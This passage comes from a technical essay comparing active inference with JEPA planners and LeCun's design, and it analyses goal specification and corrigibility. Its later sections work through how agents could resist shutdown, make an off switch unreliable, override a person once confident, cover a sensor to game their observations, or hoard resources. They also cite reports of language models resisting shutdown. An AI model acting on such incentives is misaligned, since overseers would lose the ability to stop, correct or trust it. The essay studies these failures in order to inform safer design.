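Arnez and Gomez-Villa argue that it nearly is, provided that SIGReg has shaped its embeddings. They start with training. Variational free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and accuracy normally requires a model of how states cause observations. A JEPA has no such model. They therefore replace accuracy with the mutual information between embedding and observation, which measures how much the embedding reveals about what the agent saw. The objective becomes

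F<sup>+</sup> = D<sub>KL</sub>[q(s|x) ‖ p(s)] − I(S; X)

The first term corresponds to the JEPA's prediction error. If the actual and predicted embeddings are the centres of two Gaussian distributions, each with equal variance in every direction, the divergence between them is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ², plus a constant, where σ² is the variance of the prediction. Converting prediction error into nats therefore requires a value for σ. An error of 0.3 contributes 4.5 nats if σ is 0.1 but only 0.18 if σ is 0.5.

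The second term corresponds to the regulariser. An encoder without noise would make the mutual information infinite, so Arnez and Gomez-Villa assume that a small, constant amount of noise enters every embedding. The information is then the entropy of the embeddings minus a constant. For a given total variance, entropy is highest when the distribution is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, which is the distribution SIGReg enforces. If SIGReg succeeds, the information is at its maximum and only the prediction error is left to reduce. VICReg's variance-based estimate is an upper bound on entropy, so a network can score well even if its embeddings have less entropy than the estimate, as with the cube.

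They conclude that the loss with SIGReg is a variational free energy and remains an upper bound on surprise. The claim about the bound seems to go too far. They obtain F<sup>+</sup> by adding ln p(x) to F. Since F is at least −ln p(x), the sum is at least zero, but it can be lower than surprise. In the corridor example, the exact posterior gives F = 0.598, which equals surprise, and adding ln 0.55 brings it down to 0. If p(x) is the fixed distribution of the data, the added term doesn't depend on the encoder. The loss then matches free energy up to a constant, and minimising it could still lead to the same network as minimising F.

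#### Planning costs and expected free energy

For planning, Arnez and Gomez-Villa let P* be a Gaussian distribution centred on the goal's embedding. The negative log preference is then the squared distance to the goal, divided by twice the variance of P*, plus a constant. So a JEPA planner increases pragmatic value when it moves towards its goal embedding. The calculation is the same as for the agent that wanted 37 degrees and predicted 35, with embeddings in place of temperatures.

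The next term is information gain about the model's parameters, called novelty in the standard agent. A designer can estimate it by training several predictors and measuring how much their forecasts differ. If the forecasts agree, the agent has little to learn from trying the action. PLDM, another JEPA planner, has a cost based on this disagreement, and Arnez and Gomez-Villa identify that cost with the information gain in G.

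The identification depends on the sign of the disagreement term. G subtracts information gain, so disagreement makes a plan more attractive. Arnez and Gomez-Villa write the JEPA planning cost as the goal cost *plus* the disagreement cost times a weight, β. With a positive weight, disagreement makes a plan less attractive, so the planner avoids what an active inference agent would explore. Suppose two plans each have a goal cost of 2, and the predictors disagree by 0.5 nats about the first but agree about the second. G is 1.5 for the first plan and 2 for the second, so an active inference agent chooses the first. With β at 1, the planning cost is 2.5 for the first and 2 for the second, so the planner chooses the second. A cautious designer may well want this, since the model's predictions are least reliable where its predictors disagree.

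According to Arnez and Gomez-Villa, no current JEPA planner has a counterpart to one term of G, the expected information gain about future states, which they call the state-epistemic value. With constant noise, this term equals the entropy of the future embeddings under a policy, minus a constant. It would draw an agent towards policies that could lead to many different situations. They present its absence as the main gap between the two approaches and say that adding it would turn a JEPA planner into a complete active inference agent.

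The earlier examples suggest caution about adding it in this form. In the standard agent, ambiguity cancels the appeal of a sensor that gives random readings. In Arnez and Gomez-Villa's model, ambiguity is the same for every policy, so it can't cancel that appeal. If the food example followed their assumptions, the cue that reveals the food and the arrow that points at random would both score 0.916. The agent would avoid valuing the arrow as much as the cue only if its encoder had learned to leave the arrow out of the embedding. JEPA training encourages encoders to drop unpredictable details, but the agent's curiosity would depend on how well its encoder had dropped them. The same term would also make the agent play the 70/30 lottery.

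#### What the assumptions leave out

The result is theoretical, and Arnez and Gomez-Villa leave testing its predictions to later experiments. They predict that embeddings trained with SIGReg will vary about equally in every direction, while those trained with VICReg will vary much more in some directions than in others. They also predict that plans with a lower cost will succeed more reliably under SIGReg. LeWorldModel trains more smoothly than PLDM, but Arnez and Gomez-Villa accept that this proves little because the two systems differ in other ways. A fair test would train the same architecture once with each regulariser. They used the Lean theorem prover to check the core algebra of their results, which can catch errors in the derivation but can't show that the assumptions describe a real system.

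Real JEPAs add no noise to their embeddings, and SIGReg enforces a perfect Gaussian only with unlimited data and unlimited projections. Arnez and Gomez-Villa show that when enforcement falls slightly short, the resulting error is proportionally small, so these two assumptions may do little harm. The exact result also requires SIGReg, and LeWorldModel is the only planner they discuss that meets this requirement. They place PLDM's VICReg-style regulariser outside the exact case, and DINO-WM plans with a frozen encoder trained by a different method.

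A more serious problem is that the planner treats distance to the goal's embedding as a measure of distance to the goal in the world. Klindt and colleagues proved that a JEPA can recover the world's underlying variables up to a rotation, which would preserve distances, but only for a certain kind of Gaussian world and when the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as the world has variables. LeWorldModel's embedding has 192 dimensions, far more than the number of variables in its world. Nobody has shown that the guarantee extends to this case, and it also requires training data that broadly cover the world's possible states.

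Distance is also symmetrical, even though actions often can't be reversed. A robot can knock a cup off a table and break it, but it can't restore the cup from the pieces, although the distance between the two states is the same in both directions. Arnez and Gomez-Villa reply that preferences can be symmetrical as long as the world model correctly predicts which changes are possible. This works if the planner looks far enough ahead. If it doesn't, it uses the remaining distance to estimate the remaining effort, and may move towards a state from which it can't reach the goal.

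Predictions become less accurate the further ahead the agent looks, because each one starts from the previous one. If an error in the embedding grows by 10% at every step, the squared error is about 45 times as large after 20 steps. Arnez and Gomez-Villa argue that replanning after every action removes the problem, since the agent then starts again from a real observation. This keeps errors from building up in the agent's estimate of its present state, but the agent still chooses each action by comparing predicted futures, and errors accumulate in those predictions however often it replans.

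### Adding probabilities to a JEPA

Huang's VJEPA, a separate project from Meta's V-JEPA, is trained to predict a distribution over future embeddings, which gives the agent a measure of how uncertain each forecast is. This is more direct than finding probabilities implicit in an ordinary JEPA. Huang tested VJEPA in a small simulated world with a "noisy TV", a source of strong but irrelevant random input. VJEPA filtered out the noise, while models trained to reconstruct the whole observation failed to track the relevant signal.

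Huang states that VJEPA leaves out preferences, policy evaluation and any model of how states cause observations, so it covers an active inference agent's beliefs about hidden states but not its choices. Arnez and Gomez-Villa call VJEPA the easy case, since connecting a model that already has probabilities to free energy takes no special argument. Their own account covers more of the agent, but it relies on assumptions that VJEPA doesn't need.

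An extension called BJEPA multiplies the world model's predicted distribution by a second distribution, which can express a goal or a physical constraint. A designer can give the agent a new task by replacing the second distribution, without retraining the world model. But multiplying a forecast by a goal is what made the temperature agent believe the temperature was 36 degrees when its sensor read 35. A planner can use the product as a target, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

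## Are goals written as priors easier to read and to change?

A planning agent stores its goals in P*, apart from its estimates of the world, so in principle a person can read and change these goals. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, base an argument about governance on this in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026). They say that an observer can work out why the agent took a particular action by inspecting its beliefs, preferences, predictions and policies one by one, and they contrast this with deep networks trained end to end to output actions. They expect that as agents get better at seeking information for themselves, outside constraints will become less effective and governance will depend more on adjusting prior preferences.

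The worked example is a T-shaped maze with three actions and four possible observations, including cheese and a shock. The argument is convincing for a model of that size, but it gets weaker as more of the model is learned.

### Reading the goal in a small model

Sajid and colleagues' 2019 paper includes a frozen lake with nine squares. A Frisbee is on one of two squares and a hole is on the other. The agent can get a positive score at the Frisbee, a negative score at the hole, or a neutral score. Its preferences are 4 nats for the positive score and −4 for the negative score. If the neutral score counts as 0, P* is 0.982 for positive, 0.018 for neutral and 0.0003 for negative. A reader can see from these numbers that the agent wants the Frisbee and prefers it to the hole by a factor of e<sup>8</sup>, or about 3,000. A reward function for the same lake is just as short and clear.

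The list shows the agent's preferences, but a reader needs the rest of the model to predict what the agent will do. In one variant, Sajid and colleagues penalised the hole and gave the agent no preference for the Frisbee. The agent scored zero and used all 15 of its moves in every episode. Under its model, the hole could be on either of the two squares, so it avoided both, including the one with the Frisbee. A reader who saw only the list might not predict the zero score, since an agent with no preferences at all wandered about and sometimes came across the Frisbee, averaging 44 out of 100. Two reinforcement learning agents with the same penalty also scored zero.

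Wilson and colleagues say that when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault lies in its beliefs, its preferences or its model's assumptions, because the decision rule always minimises G. This narrows the search, and in the frozen lake it would lead an engineer to the fault. But an agent that prunes its search tree or acts from habit only approximately minimises G, so the approximation can also be at fault.

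### Reading the goal in a learned model

Larger agents use neural networks, and Mazzaglia and colleagues describe four ways to write P* for them. The most readable is a preference over observations, such as a picture of the finished task. Researchers have rarely used it, because agents have difficulty matching an image with thousands of pixels. A picture also includes details that the designer doesn't care about, such as the lighting.

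A second option is a preference over the agent's internal states. If the designer has a picture of the goal, the agent's encoder can convert it into a preferred state, and researchers have done this with robots. The stored goal is then an embedding, perhaps 192 numbers long, and a person learns almost nothing from reading it. The numbers are hard to label because, as Mazzaglia and colleagues explain, the internal states only have to account for the agent's observations. They need not match the states of the world, and two agents in the same world may organise them differently. A network that learns by reconstructing images may also leave out something small but important, because a few wrong pixels hardly affect its training loss. If the encoder leaves out a glass on the floor, no preference over its embeddings can make the robot avoid the glass.

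The third option is a preference for high values of a reward signal. This is easy to read, but it shows only that the agent is meant to seek a high score, so anyone who wants to know what raises the score has to read the reward function. The fourth is to let the agent learn its preferences. Mazzaglia and colleagues conclude that how to define preferences is still unresolved for many practical applications.

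Wilson and colleagues recognise part of this problem, writing that a model is easier to explain when each of its state variables corresponds to a meaningful feature of the environment. Engineers can ensure this correspondence when they write a model by hand, but they have to check whether it holds in a model they train.

### How relearning changes what a preference means

The current observation model determines what a preference over a learned state means. Suppose an encoder represents a room's temperature as the number of standard deviations above the average in its training data. A regulariser such as SIGReg pushes an encoder towards a scale like this. The training data come from winter, with an average of 19 degrees and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The designer wants 21 degrees, so P* is centred on 1.

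In summer, the designer retrains the encoder on new data, with an average of 26 degrees and a standard deviation of 3. P* is still centred on 1, but 1 now means 29 degrees. An auditor who compared the two versions of P* would find them identical, even though the agent would now be heating the room to 29. The meaning of 1 can also change when the data stay the same. The regulariser's penalty is the same whether the encoder's numbers rise or fall with temperature, so retraining on the winter data could produce an encoder whose numbers rise as the room gets colder, and 1 would then mean 17 degrees.

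The designer can fix this by keeping an example of the goal and encoding it again after each retraining. A stored reading of 21 degrees becomes −1.67 on the summer scale, and centring P* there restores the original goal. This works only if the new encoder still represents the feature that matters. An agent that keeps learning while it works must be corrected repeatedly, since its scale may shift a little with every update.

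A preference over raw observations doesn't shift in this way, because a reading of 21 on the thermometer is still 21 after retraining. But the preference is then about the reading, so the agent could satisfy it by warming only the sensor.

When an agent upgrades or replaces its model of the world, the new model may have no state that corresponds to the old goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for any agent whose goal refers to states or objects in its model. The original goal may no longer be well defined, in which case the agent can't plan towards it until the goal is redefined in terms of the new model. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for doing this.

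The corridor robot shows how awkward the choice can be. Its P* gives 0.95 to "closed" and 0.05 to "open". If a better model splits "closed" into "locked" and "unlocked", the old P* doesn't determine how to divide the 0.95. Putting it all on "locked" could shut people out of the building. An even split gives each state 0.475, which keeps the total preference for a closed door at 0.95 but has an effect nobody wanted, even though the split looks neutral. A plan that is sure to leave the door locked, or sure to leave it unlocked, now has a risk of −ln 0.475 = 0.744 nats, while a plan that leaves the lock to chance has a risk of only 0.051. The robot would therefore randomise the lock rather than settle on either position, for the same reason that the agent with the 70/30 preferences chose the lottery.

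### Changing the goal of a running agent

Editing P* is much easier than interpreting it. Suppose the corridor robot knows that the door is open and that pushing always shuts it. With the original preferences, pushing has a risk of 0.051 nats and waiting has a risk of 2.996, so the softmax gives pushing a probability of 0.95. If the designer swaps the two numbers in P*, that probability falls to 0.05 the next time the robot plans. The A and B arrays stay the same, because the robot can use the same knowledge of doors to keep them open.

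Goals written as priors are easier to read and change than goals spread through an agent's trained weights. When a network has learned from rewards to map situations directly to actions, changing the reward function has no effect until someone retrains the network. An engineer can't point to the weights that hold the old goal, or be sure that retraining has removed it.

But any planner with a separate objective has the same advantage. A designer can redirect a JEPA planner by giving it a different goal image, and LeCun's proposed agent by changing its cost function. A reinforcement learning agent that plans with a learned model and a written reward function is just as easy to redirect. None of these needs its goal to be a probability distribution. Wanting goals that people can change at run time is therefore a good reason to build a planner, but not to choose active inference over other planners.

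In all these planners, an edit to the objective affects only the parts of the agent that use it. A network that proposes actions from habit learned them under the old P*, so it would still propose pushing the door shut after the designer had swapped the numbers. The critic in LeCun's design has the same problem, since it learned to predict the old costs. To change the goal completely, the designer has to retrain or switch off such components.

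A new goal may also require further training of the world model, even though the two are specified separately. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe models that represent only what is needed to predict reward, which makes them smaller and easier to train. Such a model may lack features that a new goal depends on. An agent also learns most about the places its old goal took it to, as Torresan and colleagues found with agents that followed a marked route. The designer can give such an agent a new destination immediately, but the agent may not know how to get there.

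### Preferences learned by counting

So far a person has chosen P*, but the agent can also learn it, usually by counting. The agent keeps a count for each outcome, adds to it whenever the outcome occurs, whether or not the outcome is good for anyone, and divides by the total to get a preference. (The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.) If the counts are 8 and 2, its preference for the first outcome is 0.80. If it then encounters the second outcome 20 times, the counts become 8 and 22, and its preference for the first falls to 8/30 = 0.27. The agent now pursues the second outcome, so it encounters that outcome more often and the new preference grows stronger.

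In 2019, Sajid and colleagues tried this on the frozen lake, starting the agent with equal counts for every score. In one set of simulations, the agent kept falling into the hole, which it couldn't leave, and it learned to prefer the hole. In another, it kept reaching the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. When they let the agent learn about the lake at the same time, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

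They do not regard this as a failure. By their standard, an agent succeeds if it learns and maintains a consistent set of behaviours, whatever an observer thinks of them. They also say that "ulterior motives" are clearly undesirable in agents when someone has specified the problem to be solved. Most people who deploy an agent have specified one.

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), Sajid, Tigas and colleagues extended the method to neural networks in a system called Pepper. They trained a world model and then froze its weights, so any later change in behaviour had to come from the preferences. The agent began with uniform preferences over its learned states and updated the counts after every episode. The researchers also tested a version that counted reward readings.

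In a larger frozen lake with the reward removed, agents that counted states stayed within a small area when the map was constant, and became steadily more confident that they preferred that area. When the map changed every 20 steps, they ranged more widely. When it changed at every step, they again repeated themselves, heading for one of two locations regardless of the map.

In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls. Some that started next to a wall didn't move at all. Sajid and colleagues attributed this partly to how quickly the counts for grey walls built up. Nobody had chosen grey walls as a goal. Learned preferences are also hard to read. The counts were available, but they referred to learned states without names, so the researchers demonstrated the preference by measuring how much of each image was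 grey and following the agents' paths.

Pepper takes away most of people's authority over the goal. Its designers acknowledge that removing the reward removes "the only clear communication channel" through which a designer can control the agent. They consider the method unsuitable for autonomous vehicles and other settings that need control, unless someone first establishes precise preferences under supervision.

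The designer can limit how much experience changes the agent's preferences by starting with larger counts or adding less to them per encounter. If the agent starts with counts of 800 and 200 instead of 8 and 2, 20 encounters with the second outcome lower the first preference only from 0.80 to 0.78. With the original 8 and 2, adding a tenth of a count per encounter would lower it to 0.67. The designer can also stop the counting or delete the accumulated counts. When Sajid and colleagues removed the accumulated counts, their agents explored consistently. Without such limits, the environment determines the goal, so anyone who controls what the agent encounters can change its goal without access to its code.

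### Preferences learned from experts

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, give people back some of this control by learning preferences from demonstrations. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from an expert to predict which observation the expert would reach next. This prediction serves as P* and depends on the agent's situation, which helps with the mountain-car problem. A P* centred on the hilltop penalises the car for first backing away, but the learned P* favours this move because the expert makes it.

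They tested the method on three standard control tasks, with 50 runs of each. On the mountain car, agents with a hand-written preference for the goal learned very little, while those with learned preferences solved the task. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the hand-written preference only slowed learning. For Acrobot, which requires swinging up a two-link arm, they found the goal too ambiguous to write by hand.

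The method did about as well as copying the expert's actions on the mountain car and Acrobot, and worse on CartPole. It did better on the mountain car and CartPole than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from behaviour. The information-gain term made no significant difference. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple and that training was unstable. Their experts were also trained reinforcement learning agents from a public collection, so the preferences came indirectly from the reward functions used to train those agents.

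With this method, people set the goal by choosing the demonstrations, but they can no longer edit it at run time. To change the goal, they need new demonstrations and have to retrain the preference network. They then have to retrain the network that estimates G, because it was trained under the old preferences. The learned P* is also harder to interpret than a hand-written one. Readers can see from it that backing away from the hill is preferred, but not whether that is the goal or a step towards it.

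When an agent works with a person, its designer must also decide whose preferences P* should contain. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) points out that both partners have preferences and that these can differ for good reasons. The benefits of a teaching system may appear only after many sessions, but the system needs preferences that guide its behaviour within a single session. Its designer might therefore write a preference for the student attempting each problem before seeing the answer. Anyone could read and change that preference, but would need evidence from outside the model to know whether it helped the student learn.

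## Would an active inference agent stay within limits and let itself be stopped?

A person can rewrite P* only if the running agent allows it, and by then the agent may already have done serious harm. Some advocates of active inference think their agents are less likely to go to extremes in the first place. *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, a post on VERSES's website, claims that objectives based on homeostasis are "intrinsically self-limiting", whereas an agent can in principle go on maximising reward without bound. Homeostasis is a body's process of keeping quantities such as temperature close to a set level. VERSES adds that such objectives may avoid reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its objective in a way its designer didn't want.

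### Where the limit comes from

The claim about limits is right in one respect. With a finite list of outcomes, risk and ambiguity are never negative, so an agent that brings their sum to zero has nothing more to gain. The novelty term removes this lower limit while the agent is still learning its model. An agent rewarded for each paperclip can always gain more by making another.

How soon the agent reaches the floor depends on P*. VERSES gives no worked example, so the figures below are illustrative, not published results. Suppose an agent looks after a machine and can always see whether it is in order, so G is just the divergence from P*. The last column gives the average surprise, which a maximiser of ln P* would reduce.

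| Predicted probability of "in order" | Divergence, P* = 0.99 | Divergence, P* = 0.9999 | Average surprise, P* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 0.9999 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.011 |

If P* assigns "in order" a probability of 0.99, an agent that already achieves 0.99 gains nothing by reaching 0.999. If P* assigns it 0.9999, the same step cuts the divergence from 0.036 to 0.001, so the agent again has a reason to seek more security. Because the agent adds up G over its whole horizon, the reduction comes to 3.5 nats over 100 steps, enough for a softmax over two plans to give the more secure one a probability of 0.97. The agent therefore has a reason to hoard spare parts or lock people out of the room if doing so increases security.

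An agent that maximises ln P* never stops, because its average surprise keeps falling, as the last column shows. So VERSES has identified a real difference. But the limit comes from the same entropy term that made the agent play the 70/30 lottery, and it also gives the agent a reason to reduce reliability that exceeds the target. If the machine normally runs 99.9% of the time, an agent with P* at 0.99 would gain 0.007 nats by letting it fail more often. Few owners would want that, and an owner who sets P* to 0.9999 to prevent it restores the agent's drive for more security.

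Homeostatic goals make more sense for quantities that can be too high as well as too low. If P* for the number of paperclips is a normal distribution centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 5, then making 200 paperclips is 200 nats worse than making 100. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the well-known thought experiment of a runaway paperclip maker as one case of a wider difficulty with balancing several objectives. All animals can balance objectives, but engineers usually just take a weighted sum of them.

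Giving an agent a target level for each quantity encourages it to keep them in balance. Suppose a robot can let one quantity drift 3 units from its target, or let two quantities drift 1.5 units each. If the penalty is the total drift, the options tie. If each quantity has a normal preference distribution with a variance of 1, the penalty is 4.5 nats for the first option and 2.25 for the second, so the robot spreads the drift. But a designer could give a reward maximiser the same squared penalty, so the benefit comes from having a target, not from active inference.

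VERSES's argument about reward hacking is weaker. VERSES argues that a fixed cost function stays open to exploitation, whereas the definition of homeostasis depends on a generative model that can change over time. But an agent whose target changes with its model can also reduce its error by changing the target. Sajid and colleagues' agents did something like this when they came to prefer the hole they kept falling into.

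### Shutdown as an outcome

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes its definition from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, which adds that rational agents have incentives by default to resist being shut down or having their preferences changed. The formula for G doesn't determine whether an active inference agent is corrigible. The designer has to decide how to represent shutdown in the model, and the obvious choices all cause problems.

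Suppose P* gives 0.99 to running and 0.01 to being off. Accepting certain shutdown then scores −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats, while blocking the switch scores −ln 0.99 = 0.01 nats. The softmax favors the lower score and gives blocking a probability of 0.99.

The designer might try to make the agent indifferent by giving shutdown and survival a preferred probability of 0.5 each. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Soares and colleagues with a general way of altering a utility function so that the agent doesn't mind being off. A utility maximiser that values both outcomes equally has no reason to tamper with the switch, but an active inference agent does. Certain shutdown and certain survival each score 0.693 nats, while a switch that works half the time scores 0 because the agent's predictions then match P*, so the agent would prefer to make the switch unreliable.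 Raising β fixed the lottery problem by making preferences more extreme, but it doesn't help here because it leaves two equal probabilities unchanged.

Even if the designer leaves shutdown out of P*, the agent's task can give it a reason to keep running. The corridor robot's P* assigns a probability of 0.95 to a closed door, and the robot can't push the door once someone has turned it off. If the door is open and nobody else will close it, accepting shutdown has a risk of 2.996 nats per step, compared with 0.051 for carrying on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this point to Omohundro, who in 2008 identified self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal.

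The opposite problem arises if the planner stops adding up G at shutdown. Risk and ambiguity can only increase G, so an agent with a hard job that adds 0.5 nats per step expects to accumulate 10 nats over 20 steps, but nothing more if it turns itself off. To minimize G, it would shut itself down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates five requirements for corrigibility from Soares and colleagues, one of which is that the agent must not try to press its own shutdown button. Any successors or sub-agents it builds must also respect shutdown commands.

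*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach: building agents that behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen. In active inference, the designer would leave shutdown out of the B array. The agent wouldn't resist shutdown because it would never predict it, but it also wouldn't try to keep the switch working. And an agent that learns B from experience might discover shutdown by watching someone turn off another robot.

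More elaborate designs do better in theory. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs an agent that meets six requirements, provided that three formal conditions hold, the world lets the agent avoid triggering a penalty term, and the agent's builders take some physical precautions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem. It also noted that its own definition of shutdown is weak, because an agent may resist for a while, or influence the decision improperly, as long as it shuts down later. The 2025 paper on core safety values offers a proof of corrigibility for a single round of a shutdown game. Over longer periods, it bounds the probability of a violation when the agent's learning and planning errors are small.

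The proofs for such designs don't automatically carry over when a designer converts their utilities into P*. In the 50/50 example, preferences that make a utility maximiser indifferent give an active inference agent a reason to interfere.

### Does the theory build in self-preservation?

Writers on active inference often describe agents as gathering evidence for their own existence. Lowering surprise is the same as raising model evidence, and a living thing's model describes the conditions under which it stays alive. On this view, an organism's other goals follow from self-preservation. An artificial agent built on the same principle might then be harder to stop than one that values survival only as a means to other goals.

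Roman Leventov, who defended the theory against Byrnes, has argued that an advanced agent might have a prior that it is a free-energy-minimising agent, and might sometimes rank this above the priors that people had added to align it. Leventov thought leaving the prior out might not help, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would probably form the belief by reading about active inference. But Leventov was unsure whether the prior means anything more than that one can describe adaptive behaviour as minimising surprise.

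An engineer can reply that a planning agent has only the preferences in its C array. Reading that it minimises free energy gives the agent a true belief about itself but doesn't change P*. The description also fits an agent that obeys its off switch, since that agent minimises free energy until someone presses the switch. This is a good reply for an agent with a fixed P*, although the robot with an unfinished task still has its instrumental reason to resist being switched off.

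The reply fails for an agent that learns its preferences by counting outcomes. The agent can observe only while it is running, so it never observes itself switched off. If it starts with a count of 1 each for being on and being off, then after 98 steps the counts are 99 and 1. Its preference for being off has fallen to 0.01, which gives accepting shutdown a penalty of 4.6 nats, although nobody gave the agent a preference for survival.

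In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) takes the more hopeful view that the drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility. But an unexpected correction is itself a surprise, and an agent can make such surprises rarer either by learning what people want or by stopping them from intervening.

Wen also expects groups of these agents to develop strategies for self-preservation, and advises researchers to watch what obsolete agents do when they face removal. The main safeguard would require agents to state any instrumental goals in ordinary language, as extensions of the preferences people gave them. Wen proposes testing how agents respond to feedback mid-task and how far they drift from their original constraints, but acknowledges that the predictions are hypothetical.

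Wen's agents would use a language model to propose plans, and such models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. According to The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found in 2025 that models such as OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down even when explicitly told to allow it. In March 2026, researchers at two Californian universities found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sometimes cooperated to avoid shutdown. An active inference agent that chose among a language model's proposals could inherit this tendency, though the systems tested weren't active inference agents.

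### Deference from uncertainty about what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give the agent a reason to accept shutdown. In their off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. The robot knows that its estimate of the action's value to the person may be wrong. Suppose the value is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the value and stops the robot whenever it is negative, waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, because letting the person decide has the highest expected value.

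This incentive can disappear. If the person chooses wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than acting. But if the robot is also 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 7.5, so the robot overrides the person. This is why the 2018 literature review says the approach needs assumptions about human rationality and the agent's level of uncertainty. *ARCHES* cites a 2017 paper by Carey showing that an agent may still resist correction if its designer specifies the uncertainty badly.

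The standard active inference agent is uncertain about the world but not about P*, so its curiosity doesn't lead it to ask whether its goal is right. A designer could make the person's wish a hidden state and give the agent a preference for approval. Suppose P* gives approval 0.95, and the corridor robot is 60% sure that the person wants the door shut. The robot defers, because leaving the decision to someone who always chooses correctly has a G of 0.051, compared with 0.556 for pushing without asking.

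But once the robot is about 87% sure, pushing has the lower score, even though the person never makes a mistake. At 95%, pushing scores 0 because the predicted chance of approval matches P* exactly. Its advantage over deferring is only 0.051 nats, so a softmax would barely favour pushing, but an agent that always took the lowest G would stop deferring. In the off-switch game, though, a robot never loses by deferring to a perfect judge. Raising the preference for approval to 0.999 moves the threshold to about 99.7%, so the range where pushing scores lower shrinks but doesn't disappear.

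### Tampering with the evidence

Approval is something the agent observes, and an agent can often produce an observation without producing what it normally indicates. The corridor robot could cover its draught sensor instead of shutting the door. Suppose P* assigns a probability of 0.95 to a silent sensor. The sensor fires 20% of the time even when the door is closed, so pushing the door shut has a risk of 0.140 and an ambiguity of 0.500, for a G of 0.640. A covered sensor is always silent, so covering it has a G of 0.051. A softmax over these two actions gives covering the sensor a probability of 64%. Most of the difference in G comes from ambiguity, which is zero for a covered sensor because its reading is the same in every state.

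The robot can choose this plan only if its model includes it. A small hand-written model may leave it out, but a learned model might not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why tests could miss the problem. If the score a designer specified differs from the intended score by at most ε for every possible plan, then the plan with the best specified score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan by the intended score. A small error on the tested plans doesn't guarantee this, because the error may be much larger for the plans an optimiser finds. The sensor is a fair guide to the door's state in tests where the robot can only push or wait, but not when the robot can also cover the sensor.

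Preferences over hidden states fix part of this problem. Suppose P* assigns probability 0.95 to a closed door, and the robot knows that a covered sensor reveals nothing about the door. If the door is open, covering the sensor and leaving the door alone now scores 2.996. Pushing the door shut scores 0.552, so the robot does that. But shutting the door and also covering the sensor scores 0.051, because covering the sensor still removes the ambiguity. An agent that plans further ahead may need the sensor later, but it also avoids 0.5 nats of ambiguity at every step the sensor stays covered. The designer would have to add a preference for an uncovered sensor or change the score.

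Preferences over states also depend on the agent's estimate of the state. If someone else covers the sensor and the robot's model doesn't allow for that, three silent readings raise its belief that the door is closed from 0.5 to 0.998. It then stops pushing, even if the door is open. If the robot's goal also served as its forecast, it would be further biased toward believing the door is closed.

### LeCun's fixed safety costs

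LeCun, too, wants to put limits inside the agent's objective. LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", the further training that developers use to restrain language models. In 2025, the news site Crest Africa reported that he had proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. These include "submission to humans", empathy, and simpler rules such as not running people over. His company, AMI Labs, also describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

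This has an advantage over fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which an unusual prompt may get round. LeCun's planner would calculate the safety cost of each plan it considered, whatever anyone had asked it to do. But this can prevent only the harm that the world model predicts and the cost module recognises. For the planner to avoid running people over, the module has to detect a person in a predicted embedding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also makes clear that reliably optimising an objective doesn't make an agent safe if the objective omits a critical constraint.

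LeCun's 2022 design adds separate costs together, so the agent can trade safety for other things. Suppose a self-driving car's planner assigns a cost of 100 to hitting a person and 1 to each minute of delay. A plan that saves a minute at a 0.5% risk of hitting someone adds 0.5 to the expected cost and removes 1, so the car takes the risk. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls this "boundary trading" and presents it as a structural failure of systems based on optimisation. That seems too strong, because a planner can discard every plan that breaks a rule and then optimise among the rest. But predictions are uncertain, so a rule that allows no risk would stop the car from driving, and the designer must choose a threshold. Active inference involves the same choice. Giving a harm zero probability in P* gives an infinite score to any plan with the slightest risk of it, while a probability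 above zero lets the agent trade that harm against other goals.

Making the intrinsic costs immutable also makes them hard to correct. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that people could change the agent's motives only through the configurator, which weights the costs, and that LeCun does not specify the safety terms. A fixed cost gives the agent no reason to accept an adjustment.

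Byrnes objects that some of the drives LeCun suggests would work against human control. A robot built to avoid low battery charge has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Byrnes also argues that nobody knows how to write the cost function for empathy. A network trained to recognise human happiness might give its best score to a strange scene unlike anything in its training data, and the planner would be searching for high scores. In *h jepa might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov agrees that this problem is unsolved, in humans as well as machines. Leventov suggests relying more on scientific models than on intuition, and continually bringing people's and machines' models into agreement, but doesn't call either a solution.

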